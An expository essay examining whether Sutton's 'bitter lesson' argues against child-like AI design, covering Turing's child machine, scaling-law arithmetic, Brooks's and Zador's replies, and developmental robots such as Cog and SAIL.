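# The bitter lesson as an argument against developmental and child-like AI design

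## Child machines and the bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued from the history of artificial intelligence (AI) that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat, in the long run, methods that researchers build from their own knowledge. Developmental design is the older and looser idea of building an AI by imitating some part of how children develop. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed an early version in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He described a simple learning program, which he called a child machine, that a teacher would educate into an adult mind. How far the two ideas conflict depends on which part of childhood a designer wants to copy, though people often treat them as opposed.

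### The child machine

Turing proposed the child machine as a quicker alternative to writing out a full program for the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. He thought a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that some sixty people working steadily for fifty years could finish the job, provided "nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

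Turing attributed the state of an adult mind to three things: its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that wouldn't be called education. A programmer could write just the initial state and leave the rest to teaching. Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. He assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

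Turing did not expect the first attempt to succeed. The experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

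Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, which Turing defined without reference to feelings, as signals that make the events just before them more or less likely to recur. But a teacher who had only these signals could convey very little, at most one yes or no per signal. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing at the words, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up "very sore indeed". So Turing also wanted "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language.

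Turing reported teaching one child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) explains that in the 1940s he had to work with "paper machines", meaning people who followed written rules with pencil and rubber. The machine he taught had an incomplete program, in which a "pain" signal cancelled tentative instructions and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. It learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. Anthony Oettinger had more success in 1951 with a program on Cambridge University's EDSAC computer that simulated a small child sent out shopping. The program recorded which shops stocked which goods, and on later errands it went straight to the right one.

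Turing left open how much to build into the child machine and whether it needed a body. The machine might be as simple as possible, or it might start with a complete system of logical inference, which it would then not have to learn. He saw no great need for legs or even eyes, and cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, as proof that education needs only two-way communication of some kind. Yet in 1948, as Proudfoot recounts, he had considered a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels that would roam the countryside and find things out for itself. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to make a thinking machine, but gave it up as too slow and impracticable. At the end of the 1950 paper, he suggested starting either with an abstract activity such as chess or by giving the machine good sense organs and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did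 not know which was right and thought researchers should try both.

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to some extent to predict its behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) say the remark describes a central difficulty of modern AI, whose developers can guide a system's training from outside but understand only part of what forms within it.

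### How present-day models learn

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of setting them. The computer feeds the network an example, measures how far its output falls from the target, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The term "deep learning" refers to networks with many layers of such parameters. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, express the aim of this kind of training as a minimisation, which for a set of $N$ examples comes to

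$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{error}\big(f_w(u_i),\, v_i\big)$$

Training splits each example into an input $u_i$ for the network $f$ and a target output $v_i$, then searches for the parameters $w$ that minimize the average error.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word or piece of a word from the text before it. This phase, called pretraining, uses a vast body of text that nobody has to label, because the text itself contains the answers. Further training, called post-training, shapes the model's behaviour. Developers show the model examples of good responses, then typically apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's preferences between responses into a reward signal.

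Reinforcement learning in general is learning to act better from reward. An agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training looks for the policy that on average earns the largest total reward, counted as

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward at the first step, $r_1$ the reward at the next, and so on up to the last step $T$. The number $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. When ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, explained why it had chosen Andrew Barto and Sutton, it traced this approach back to the rewards and punishments in Turing's 1950 paper. Prompted by observations from psychology, Barto and Sutton developed the idea into a general framework from the early 1980s. Sutton, who also wrote "The Bitter Lesson", therefore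 made his name with an approach that grew out of Turing's own teaching method.

A modern language model only partly resembles an educated child machine, though. Drechsler and Plump point out that a language model first acquires broad capabilities and only afterwards gets most of its training in how to behave, which is not how Turing pictured an education. Sammut (2013), in *The Child Machine vs the World Brain*, had already described machine learning moving away from Turing's picture. In his account, the field began with machines that learn step by step from a trainer or by trial and error, then turned towards what H. G. Wells called a World Brain, a permanent store of all human knowledge open to everyone. Pretraining on internet text looks like a large further step in that direction.

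### The bitter lesson

Sutton's short essay starts from the fact that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Within a single research project, the available computing power looks fixed, so researchers can do little to improve results except add their knowledge of the problem. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that cannot. Sutton accepts that building in knowledge and using more computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

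He offers four cases. In chess, most researchers had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of possible continuations. Researchers who had favored the other methods complained that people did not play chess this way. Go followed about twenty years later, after researchers had long tried to avoid search by exploiting the game's special features. The decisive addition to search in Go was learning by self-play, in which a program improves its estimates of who is winning by playing against itself.

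In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences, and did much more computation. The statistical entrants won, and deep learning later used even less human knowledge and much larger training sets. In computer vision, early researchers wrote programs to look for edges, for simple solid shapes called generalized cylinders, or for hand-designed image features. Deep networks replaced all of these methods. Sutton says the networks kept a little built-in structure, in the form of convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and certain kinds of invariance.

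Sutton draws four observations from this history: AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems; doing so always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher; in the long run the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even holds back progress; and the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. He generalises from a handful of well-known episodes, which he describes briefly and without figures, and critics have disputed how widely his observations apply.

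The essay's advice to designers goes beyond the history it recounts. Sutton holds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". He considers these part of the outside world, which a system should learn about for itself. In his view, designers should supply only "meta-methods", which are general procedures for discovering knowledge, and not the discoveries themselves.

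### Four ingredients of developmental design

Proposals to build AI like a child usually combine several ideas. In *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, for example, the psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser drew six lessons from babies for people who build intelligent machines: use many senses, develop incrementally, live in a physical world, explore, learn among more mature partners, and acquire a language. Such proposals are easier to judge when separated into four ingredients, since a machine can have any of them without the rest.

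Infant-like data is training data that roughly matches the amount or kind of experience a child gets. Smith and Gasser describe a study in which eight-month-olds played at home with either transparent or opaque buckets. A month later, the babies who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the opening in a clear box and took out the toy inside. The others reached straight for the toy and hit the wall of the box. Sight and touch together had taught the first group what a solid, see-through surface looks like. The study tested only babies, so it leaves open whether a machine could learn the same thing from training quite unlike a baby's play.

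Staged order, or a curriculum, means presenting experience in a planned sequence, usually from easy to hard. Children get one without anyone planning it as their bodies mature, because a baby who can crawl has different experiences from one who can only sit. The sequence can matter a great deal in animals. Experimenters who opened kittens' eyes early disrupted the development of smell and its later coordination with sight. Smith and Gasser add that some neural networks failed on a task when given all the data at once but succeeded when given it in order of difficulty, an approach some critics called cheating.

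Built-in structure is whatever the designer fixes before learning starts. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, favored a lot of it. McCarthy (1997), in *The Well-Designed Child*, argued that what a child learns depends on innate mental structure, very likely including the assumption that objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them. McCarthy (2007), in slides also titled *The Well-Designed Child*, complained that people had been proposing blank-slate baby machines since 1950, and argued that it works better to give a baby some knowledge from the start, as evolution did. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) calls this starting knowledge "start-up software" and focuses on intuitive physics, an early grasp of how objects behave, and intuitive psychology, an early grasp that other people have goals and beliefs. Built-in structure also includes drives such as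 intrinsic motivation, a reward that the learner generates itself, perhaps for novelty or for finding its own predictions wrong.

The remaining ingredient is a body with caregivers. Researchers in developmental robotics put a learning system in a robot and let it gain abilities gradually. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the field as combining self-directed exploration, retention of old skills and support from social partners. The body and the caregivers can be separated, since Turing would have given his child machine a teacher but no legs.

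Sutton's essay applies much more directly to some of the four than to others. It explicitly rejects built-in structure, and his list of things to leave out includes objects and multiple agents, the subject matter of intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. In his slides, McCarthy singles out three-dimensional, movable objects as the thing a robot child should know about from the start. The essay applies less clearly to drives, because a reward for surprise contains no facts about the world and could fairly be called a meta-method. Innate structure need not be designed by people either. Dupoux and colleagues want a learner with a fixed internal controller that decides when to explore, plan or act, but they propose to find the controller and the learner's starting state through an optimisation process modelled on evolution. This is at least an attempt to satisfy Sutton's request that the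 search be "by our methods, not by us".

"The Bitter Lesson" does not discuss infants' data, lesson plans, bodies or caregivers. Using it to argue against them requires the further premise that modelling a machine's experiences on a child's is another way of building in how we think we think, and that greater computing power will make doing so pointless. That premise may well be true, but chess, Go, speech and vision don't settle it, because those contests were over what to put inside the program.

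Turing would have agreed with much of Sutton's argument. He proposed the child machine as a way to replace decades of programming with learning, and he described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. Search and learning are the two methods Sutton recommends. Donald Michie, who had discussed the child machine with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, later used the idea to criticise expert systems, programs that held a human specialist's knowledge of some field. Proudfoot reports his complaint that their makers had neglected the child machine. The idea still appeals to researchers. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), a paper at one of the main machine-learning conferences, opens with Turing's question about simulating the child's mind instead of the adult's.

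Turing's plan and the bitter lesson differ over human labour. The plan depends on an experimenter clever enough to see what is wrong with each child machine, and on a teacher willing to do about as much work as teaching a human child takes. Cheaper computing does not lower the cost of either person's work.

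## The argument against childlike design, step by step

Laid out as premises, the argument that leads from Sutton's essay to a rejection of developmental design runs roughly like this:

1. Structure that researchers build from their own ideas of how minds work helps a system early on, then stops helping, and eventually holds the system back.
2. General methods, mainly search and learning, go on improving as computation gets cheaper, so they overtake systems with that kind of structure.
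3. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, and it will happen elsewhere.
4. An artificial childhood, whether it consists of infant-like data, staged lessons, innate concepts or caregivers, is structure of that kind.
5. An artificial childhood will therefore help early on and then hold the system back.
6. Researchers should put their effort into whatever wins in the long run, so they should not design a childhood.

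Steps 1 and 2 and the history in step 3 come from Sutton. The forecast in step 3 generalizes from four cases, and step 4 is not his. The last step also assumes that the long run is what matters to the system's builder. A psychologist who wants a model of how infants learn could accept step 5 and still design a system with a childhood.

### A tendency or a law

If the bitter lesson is a historical tendency, it gives researchers a reason to be wary of childlike designs, but ruling them out in advance would require something closer to a law. Sutton has described the lesson in both ways. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether it would still apply once AI systems do AI research. Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not hold for the next seventy years. Earlier in the conversation he was firmer.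 He said that developers can start with human knowledge and scale up afterwards, and that this does not have to be bad, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach and then lose to methods that scale better.

If he is right about the reason, the problem is partly that researchers are attached to the concepts they build in. A team willing to drop those concepts as soon as they stopped helping could perhaps get the early gains without the later losses. To rule this out, a critic has to show that the built-in concepts themselves cause the losses.

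In some experiments, networks with more built-in structure do lose their lead as training increases. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compared how closely various vision networks match the brain's visual cortex. With little pretraining, CORnet-S, a network designed to be brain-like, did better than vision transformers, which have much less structure specific to images. More pretraining narrowed the gap, and the transformers could overtake CORnet-S. The study measured resemblance to the brain rather than skill at a task, so it provides little evidence about which network is more useful.

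Molecular physics provides a counterexample to Sutton's advice that designers leave out symmetries. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A designer can build this rule, called rotational equivariance, into a network or let the network learn it from examples. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that networks with more symmetry built in improved faster as model size, data and computation grew, so their lead widened with scale. A tutorial, *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), acknowledges that the bitter lesson has arguably come true in two prominent cases, but calls blanket rules for or against built-in symmetry unhelpful.

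The difference may arise because the rotation rule is exactly true of molecules, so more data will never contradict it, whereas the wiring of CORnet-S is a simplified guess about the brain. Core knowledge, the early understanding of objects, agents and places that some psychologists hold to be innate, probably falls in between. Objects do continue to exist when nobody is looking, but a programmer who defines "object" also has to decide how to treat smoke, shadows and liquids.

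Sutton's four cases may also be unusually favourable to general methods. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that victory in chess and Go is clear, that speech recognition output can be compared directly with a written text, and that people can easily label most pictures. Raising a child has no such clear measure of success. The same essay offers the chess program Stockfish as evidence against Sutton. Its developers trained a neural network hundreds of times smaller than the best one from their rival Leela, combined it with their very efficient search, and beat Leela. But the example also supports Sutton, because the small network learned to judge positions better than the rules people had written.

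*The Wrong Classroom* (2019) raised a different doubt, about what the chess result proved. Early researchers cared about chess because they assumed that a machine could master it only by thinking as people do. When a machine won by other means, they learned that chess was a poor test of intelligence but came no nearer to knowing how to build an intelligent machine. That was a fair point about 1997, but it has less force now that general methods do well at so much else. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) notes that neural networks, which critics once thought good for little beyond pattern recognition, now solve Mathematical Olympiad problems and write poetry.

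### The hard and soft readings

Anna Rogers (2026) distinguishes two readings of Sutton in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. The soft reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation. The hard reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many researchers who work on language are seriously committed to the hard reading.

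A critic of developmental design is better off with a claim between the soft and hard readings of the bitter lesson, namely that a designed childhood is a poor bet given the record. The soft reading is too weak, because someone who accepts it can still think that the next case will be different. The hard reading would be strong enough, since a system that needs only scale doesn't need a childhood, but hardly anyone defends it.

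Rogers also argues that Sutton considered only the knowledge of a field that researchers build into a system, and not the knowledge of the people who produce the training data. She calls this omission a giant loophole. Language models learn from text that people had to write, so in her view scaling has made the field more dependent on handcrafted knowledge. She thinks chess and Go misled readers of the essay. A game-playing program can generate as many games as it needs and choose which positions to practise, and the information it gets is uniform in quality. Text is scarcer, and its quality varies more. Developers also select training text to raise a model's scores on particular tests, which she likens to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand.

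In slides on the post, Rogers says that letting a model write its own training text does not close the loophole. Generated text can provide more examples of a form, such as summaries or questions with answers, but people have to keep supplying the facts. That seems right for facts about people and events, but less so for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an attempted answer. In those fields a model can produce useful new training material, much as a chess program does.

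Sutton partly agrees with Rogers. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

A critic who thinks a designed childhood is hand-built structure has to decide whether knowledge learned from training data also counts as hand-built. If it doesn't, then neither recordings of a child's surroundings nor a set of graded lessons count. If it does, the bitter lesson is also an argument against ordinary pretraining, and the critic can't cite today's language models as the approach that won.

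The second result is compatible with Sutton's view, since he rejects language models as a starting point. But the alternative he described to Patel sounds much like a childhood. He said infants try things, wave their hands and move their eyes around without examples of the right movements. He thought an agent's reward should include a component for understanding its environment better, a form of intrinsic motivation. He regards formal schooling as an exception that should not be the basis for a theory of learning. So he would keep infant-like exploration but drop most of the teaching Turing proposed.

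He also pointed out to Patel that every new human child has to start again, whereas developers could copy what one machine has learned into the next. So even if cheaper computing doesn't reduce the work Turing's human teacher has to do to educate one child machine, the teacher could do that work once for any number of copies.

### Brooks's reply: count the total cost

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, the week after the essay appeared. He mainly objected that the winning systems rely on a great deal of human ingenuity that Sutton doesn't count. Image-labelling networks use convolution because their designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would require many orders of magnitude more training. People also write the labels, and for most new problems they have to design a suitable network and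 training regime. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that such a system succeeds without human knowledge.

Brooks's example is colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as having the same colour under different lights. A network trained for autonomous driving misclassified a stop sign with some pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks says people don't make that mistake because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. A designer could build in a processing stage for colour constancy, or collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn it. Brooks thinks that labelling the pictures builds in knowledge just as much as adding the processing stage does.

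He would therefore judge a method by its total cost, including human labour and electricity. In 2019, self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a human brain. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. Many networks were already too expensive for a large university department to train.

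Sutton's essay and the interview suggest how he would answer. He had already acknowledged convolution as one of the few things that modern vision networks keep. The trend from hand-designed image features to convolution matters more to him, and it has continued since he wrote, with vision transformers that mostly do without convolution too. He would probably concede that labels carry human knowledge but draw the opposite conclusion, that systems should stop depending on people for their data. He could also say that a good general-purpose network design is the kind of meta-method he wants researchers to work on.

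Rothschild argues that faster hardware and larger datasets "would have counted for little" without earlier conceptual work, in which researchers saw that they could recast language, image generation and game-playing as problems for the same kind of learning. This is the kind of human ingenuity Brooks wants to count, but it also fits Sutton's recommendation because it went into finding one learning mechanism that works across many fields.

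Brooks's warning that power consumption and slowing chips would make machine learning impractical has not held up. Developers bought more chips, built specialised ones, and put very large networks into everyday use. His rule that a method's full cost must be counted has held up better, and it applies to childlike training as much as to computing. Somebody has to record the infants, write the lessons or look after the robot, and that work has to achieve more than the same money would if spent on a larger training run.

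### What evolution built in

Brooks also observed that a person may need only a handful of examples to learn what a machine learns from billions. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) attributes much of this difference to inheritance. He cites a system that trained on more than ten million labelled examples to answer questions about pictures. A child who asked one question every second, without sleeping, would need nearly four months to ask as many. Yet a colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another deer mouse species grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

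Zador doesn't think that genes contain a finished mind, because they couldn't hold one. The human genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ letters, enough for at most about a gigabyte of information. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, each with more than a thousand connections, which makes at least $10^{14}$ connections in all. To name the target of one connection takes

$$\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37 \text{ bits}$$

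so a complete wiring list would need about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, roughly a million times too many. The genome has to make do with compact rules for growing a brain, and many of these seem to repeat the same small circuit over and over. Zador calls the restriction the genomic bottleneck. He suspects that it is useful, since rules that have to be short are more likely to be general. Convolution, with its one repeated filter, is his example of a similar constraint in artificial networks.

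People who favour developmental design can infer from this that a machine should start with some structure too. They can add that no learner is completely general. Zador cites a theorem showing that every learning method does badly on some distribution of data. Every method restricts what it can learn, so the designer can only choose which restrictions to accept.

The spider is a product of evolution, though, not of human design. In Zador's account, animal intelligence comes from two nested processes. In the outer one, evolution selects wiring rules over generations, and in the inner one, each animal learns during its own life. The outer process is a vast search that drew on the lives of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Sutton doesn't object to structure that a search discovers. The evidence from animals therefore supports giving a learner a good starting point,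 but it doesn't show that people can design one.

Zador suggests that training an artificial network does the work of both evolution and learning, and that "supervised evolution" might be as good a name for it as supervised learning. If so, a model that needs far more data than a child isn't necessarily a worse learner. Part of its training does what evolution did for the child, and a simple comparison of their data doesn't count that evolution.

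Developers still have to decide whether to repeat a search like evolution's or reuse its results. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson’s Bitter Lesson* argues that Sutton in effect wants to re-run evolution, and that he overlooks how much computation developers save by training a model to imitate human text. The savings are real, but Sutton is objecting to what happens later, when these models have to compete with systems that learn for themselves. He accepted Patel's point that people pass on complicated skills, such as seal hunting in the Arctic, through imitation, but he considers imitation a small addition to trial and error and to learning to predict what happens next.

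A designer might also copy the brain more directly. Zador hopes that new techniques for tracing the connections between neurons will reveal wiring rules that engineers can use. The engineers would then be copying something measured, whereas the researchers in Sutton's essay built in their own beliefs about how they thought. What happened to CORnet-S is a reason not to expect too much from this approach, and so is the success of transformers at language and mathematics. That success also makes Zador's stronger claim, that only a machine structured like a brain can match human abilities, look much less plausible than it did in 2019.

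### How much is a head start worth?

The value of a head start depends on how much data the learner will eventually get. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data, makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

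$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from the model's limited size and limited training data. The 2022 fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Chinchilla, the model that gave the formula its nickname, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the three terms are about 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16.

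Suppose that some built-in structure is worth ten times the data, so that a model with it learns as much from $D$ tokens as a plain model learns from $10D$. The figure of ten is invented, but the idea of an exchange rate isn't. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) sets out to measure one, starting from a theoretical claim that building in a symmetry divides the data needed by the number of transformations in it, which would be four for quarter turns. In the Chinchilla formula, structure worth ten times the data lowers the loss by

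$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} - \frac{B}{(10D)^{\beta}} = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\left(1 - 10^{-\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.28$, the bracket is about 0.48, so the structure always removes a little under half of the data term, which shrinks as the training data grows. At 100 million tokens, roughly the number of words a child has heard by early adolescence, the data term is 2.36. The structure cuts it by about 1.12, so the model gives the correct next token about three times as much probability, on a geometric average. At 15 trillion tokens, on the scale used to train large language models, the data term is only 0.084. The structure cuts it by about 0.04, which raises the probability by about 4 per cent.

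These numbers extrapolate an old fit and are only illustrative. Hoffmann and colleagues used between 5 and 500 billion tokens, so both ends of the example lie outside their range. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, also showed that the 2022 fit was faulty, mainly because the fitting program had stopped too early and the published figures were rounded. Their own fit, with $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$, gives reductions in loss of about 1.41 and 0.02, which sharpens the contrast. Even a careful fit may extrapolate poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as they were extrapolated further to larger training runs.

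The example reproduces only part of Sutton's claim, because structure that acts like extra data matters less and less but never does harm. If the structure also misdescribes the world slightly and adds a fixed 0.1 to the loss, then with the 2022 figures it helps up to about 560 billion tokens and hurts beyond that. Structure can also change how fast a model improves. If it raised $\beta$ from 0.28 to 0.30 and changed nothing else, it would be equivalent to about four times the data at 100 million tokens and about nine times at 15 trillion. The built-in symmetry in the molecular networks behaved more like this, which is why their advantage grew.

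Hoffmann and colleagues recommend that developers with more computation enlarge the model and its training data together, doubling one whenever they double the other. The head start from built-in structure fades for developers who can do that, but those who have run out of data can only enlarge the model, which doesn't change the data term. With $D$ fixed at 100 million, the 2022 formula puts the loss above 4.05 for a model of any size. Built-in structure equivalent to ten times the data would lower that limit to 2.93, which no amount of extra computation could do under the formula.

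In practice, computation could provide some of it, because a developer can train on the same data several times, while the formula assumes roughly one pass. Nobody has a good theory of this yet. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes a transition from training limited by computation to training limited by data, and lists the effects of repeated passes and data order among the open problems.

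The argument against designing a childhood is therefore strong where data grow with computation, as they do when a program plays Go against itself or checks its own proofs. It is weaker where data are limited. The supply of human text is finite, and a physical robot can't gather experience faster than real time. Some experimenters limit the data deliberately, by training a language model on only as many words as a child encounters, or by training a world model, which predicts what will happen next, on video from children's head cameras. A tenfold saving would be valuable in any of these cases, if a designed childhood can deliver one.

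## Robots built to grow up, from Cog to the iCub

From 1993 onwards, several research groups tried to build robots that would develop somewhat as children do. Most groups in this field, developmental robotics, wanted to test theories of infancy by building robots that learn in the way infants supposedly learn. They also hoped that a robot that could develop might end up with broader abilities than anyone could program by hand. A project can achieve either aim without the other. It can also produce a robot body and software that other laboratories adopt, which is useful whether or not the developmental idea is right.

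### Cog

Rodney Brooks, who replied to Sutton much later, started the best known of these projects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He and his colleague Lynn Andrea Stein had already worked on more than a hundred mobile robots, with abilities closer to an insect's than a person's. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) proposed to go straight from these to a humanoid with eyes, ears, a voice, arms and the beginnings of language. They wanted to build a prototype of a general-purpose robot and to understand human cognition. Because they believed that people build even abstract thought out of bodily experience, they wanted the robot to have a human-like torso that could lose its balance, strain under a load and warm up with effort.

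Their development plan was a chart that ran from September 1993 to September 1997. It began with eye movements and locating sounds, and went on to tracking the robot's own hand, batting at objects, grasping them, and taking turns making sounds with a person. It also included "proto language", mental rehearsal, imagination, and the emergence of "multiple drafts", the parallel streams of interpretation in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness. Brooks and Stein knew this was a lot to attempt, and wrote that the main benefits would lie "in the striving, rather than in the constructed artifact".

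Cog's designers thought the project worth trying because, for the first time, there was "plausibly enough computation available". The first version of the robot's computer could combine up to 256 processors, each running at 16 MHz. Even so, they planned to shrink the camera images well below the resolution they wanted. They also considered neural network approaches, but judged the gap between computation and neuroscience too wide for a system of this scope.

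The result was Cog, a humanoid upper body with twenty-one degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and senses that included sight, hearing, touch and balance, according to *The cog project* (1999). One skill it learned that shows what a body can add was the saccade, the rapid eye movement that brings an object to the centre of view. MIT News reported that when the researchers gave Cog a new head with completely different mechanics, they reran the same software and the robot basically relearned its saccades.

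*Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues* (Brooks, 2005), the final report to DARPA on work from 1999 to 2004, describes how Cog learned to pick out its own arm. It moved the arm and looked for motion in the camera image that matched the signals from its joints. It could then find an object that blended into the background by sweeping its arm through the area. When the arm hit the object, the object moved and the background didn't, which revealed the object's outline. By tapping objects, Cog learned to predict which way they would roll, and it could use the prediction to start or avoid a roll. In the last year of the project, people taught it short sequences of actions with tools and toys.

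The designers built in other abilities. Cog distinguished living things from objects using rules of everyday physics drawn from experiments on people. These rules were correct more than 85 per cent of the time on recorded test scenes. The team also used a face detector developed elsewhere and added simulated muscles that got tired, which made Cog's movements more human but served no obvious practical purpose.

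Cog got through a good part of the first half of the 1993 chart, but slowly. The chart scheduled Cog to track its own hand before September 1997, and the final report lists learning to locate its arm among the results for 2001 and 2002. Kismet, a robot head with an expressive face that Brooks's group built alongside Cog, had some vocal behaviour that the report calls proto-linguistic. None of the reported results corresponds to imagination or consciousness.

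The project did not achieve its practical goal. In 1994, MIT News described it as a serious attempt at "something approaching general purpose cognitive abilities". DARPA funded it with more modest targets, such as showing a robot how to open the fuel tank of a captured vehicle or stack sacks of food on a truck, but the results don't include these either. When Adams, Breazeal and colleagues recalled in *Humanoid Robots* why the project began, they mentioned only building a robot to explore theories of human intelligence.

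It is also doubtful that Cog grew up as the plan intended. Most of its stages of development were steps in the research project. One student wrote a program for attention, another wrote one for reaching, and the team connected some of these programs. Brooks and Stein had warned at the start that not all the pieces would fit. An infant's later skills grow out of its earlier ones, but Cog's did so in only a few cases, such as when it used its knowledge of its own arm to find objects.

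Work on Cog ended gradually. The results for the final year, up to July 2004, are spread over seven machines, including a wheeled robot that could shove open a partly closed door and a new humanoid, Domo, with force sensors in most of its joints. Seven people had earned doctorates with the programme's support, and two of them, Cynthia Breazeal and Brian Scassellati, had become professors at MIT and Yale. This counts for something if the benefit was meant to come from the attempt itself. Visitors' reactions were a poorer measure of success, since Brooks said in *A Talk by Rodney Brooks* that Cog seemed "eerily human" to people when it had very little content inside it.

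### SAIL and the robot without a task

Juyang Weng, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, thought robots like Cog relied too much on their programmers. In *Developmental Robots*, Weng and Zhang objected that Brooks's group programmed Cog by hand, off-line, so it could not learn while interacting with people. This was less true by 2003, when a trainer could teach Cog arm movements through touch, but the objection shows what Weng wanted to do differently.

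In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, Weng, McClelland and colleagues set out the alternative in the journal *Science* in 2001. Normally, an engineer starts with a task, decides how the machine should represent it, and writes a program. Any learning only adjusts numbers within that representation. Weng and colleagues wanted the engineer to know nothing about the tasks. The engineer would design a body, write a general developmental program and switch the robot on, and people would then "raise" it. Weng and Zhang express the difference as two functions:

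$$A = H(E_c, T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A(0) = H(E_c)$$

On the left, a human programmer $H$ uses the robot's working conditions $E_c$ and a task $T$ to build a finished robot $A$. On the right, the programmer knows only the conditions, such as whether the robot will work on land or under water, and builds $A(0)$, the robot at birth. After that, teachers can influence it only through its sensors and body. Weng's project page, *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as keeping the skull closed.

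Weng and colleagues cited an experiment on ferrets to support the idea. When researchers connected the nerves from the eyes to the hearing pathway early in life, the part of the brain that normally processes sound developed a representation of visual input, and the animals learned to do visual tasks with it. The same learning principles apparently work for sight and sound, so perhaps one fairly simple program could learn both. However, the experiment doesn't show how simple the underlying learning mechanism is.

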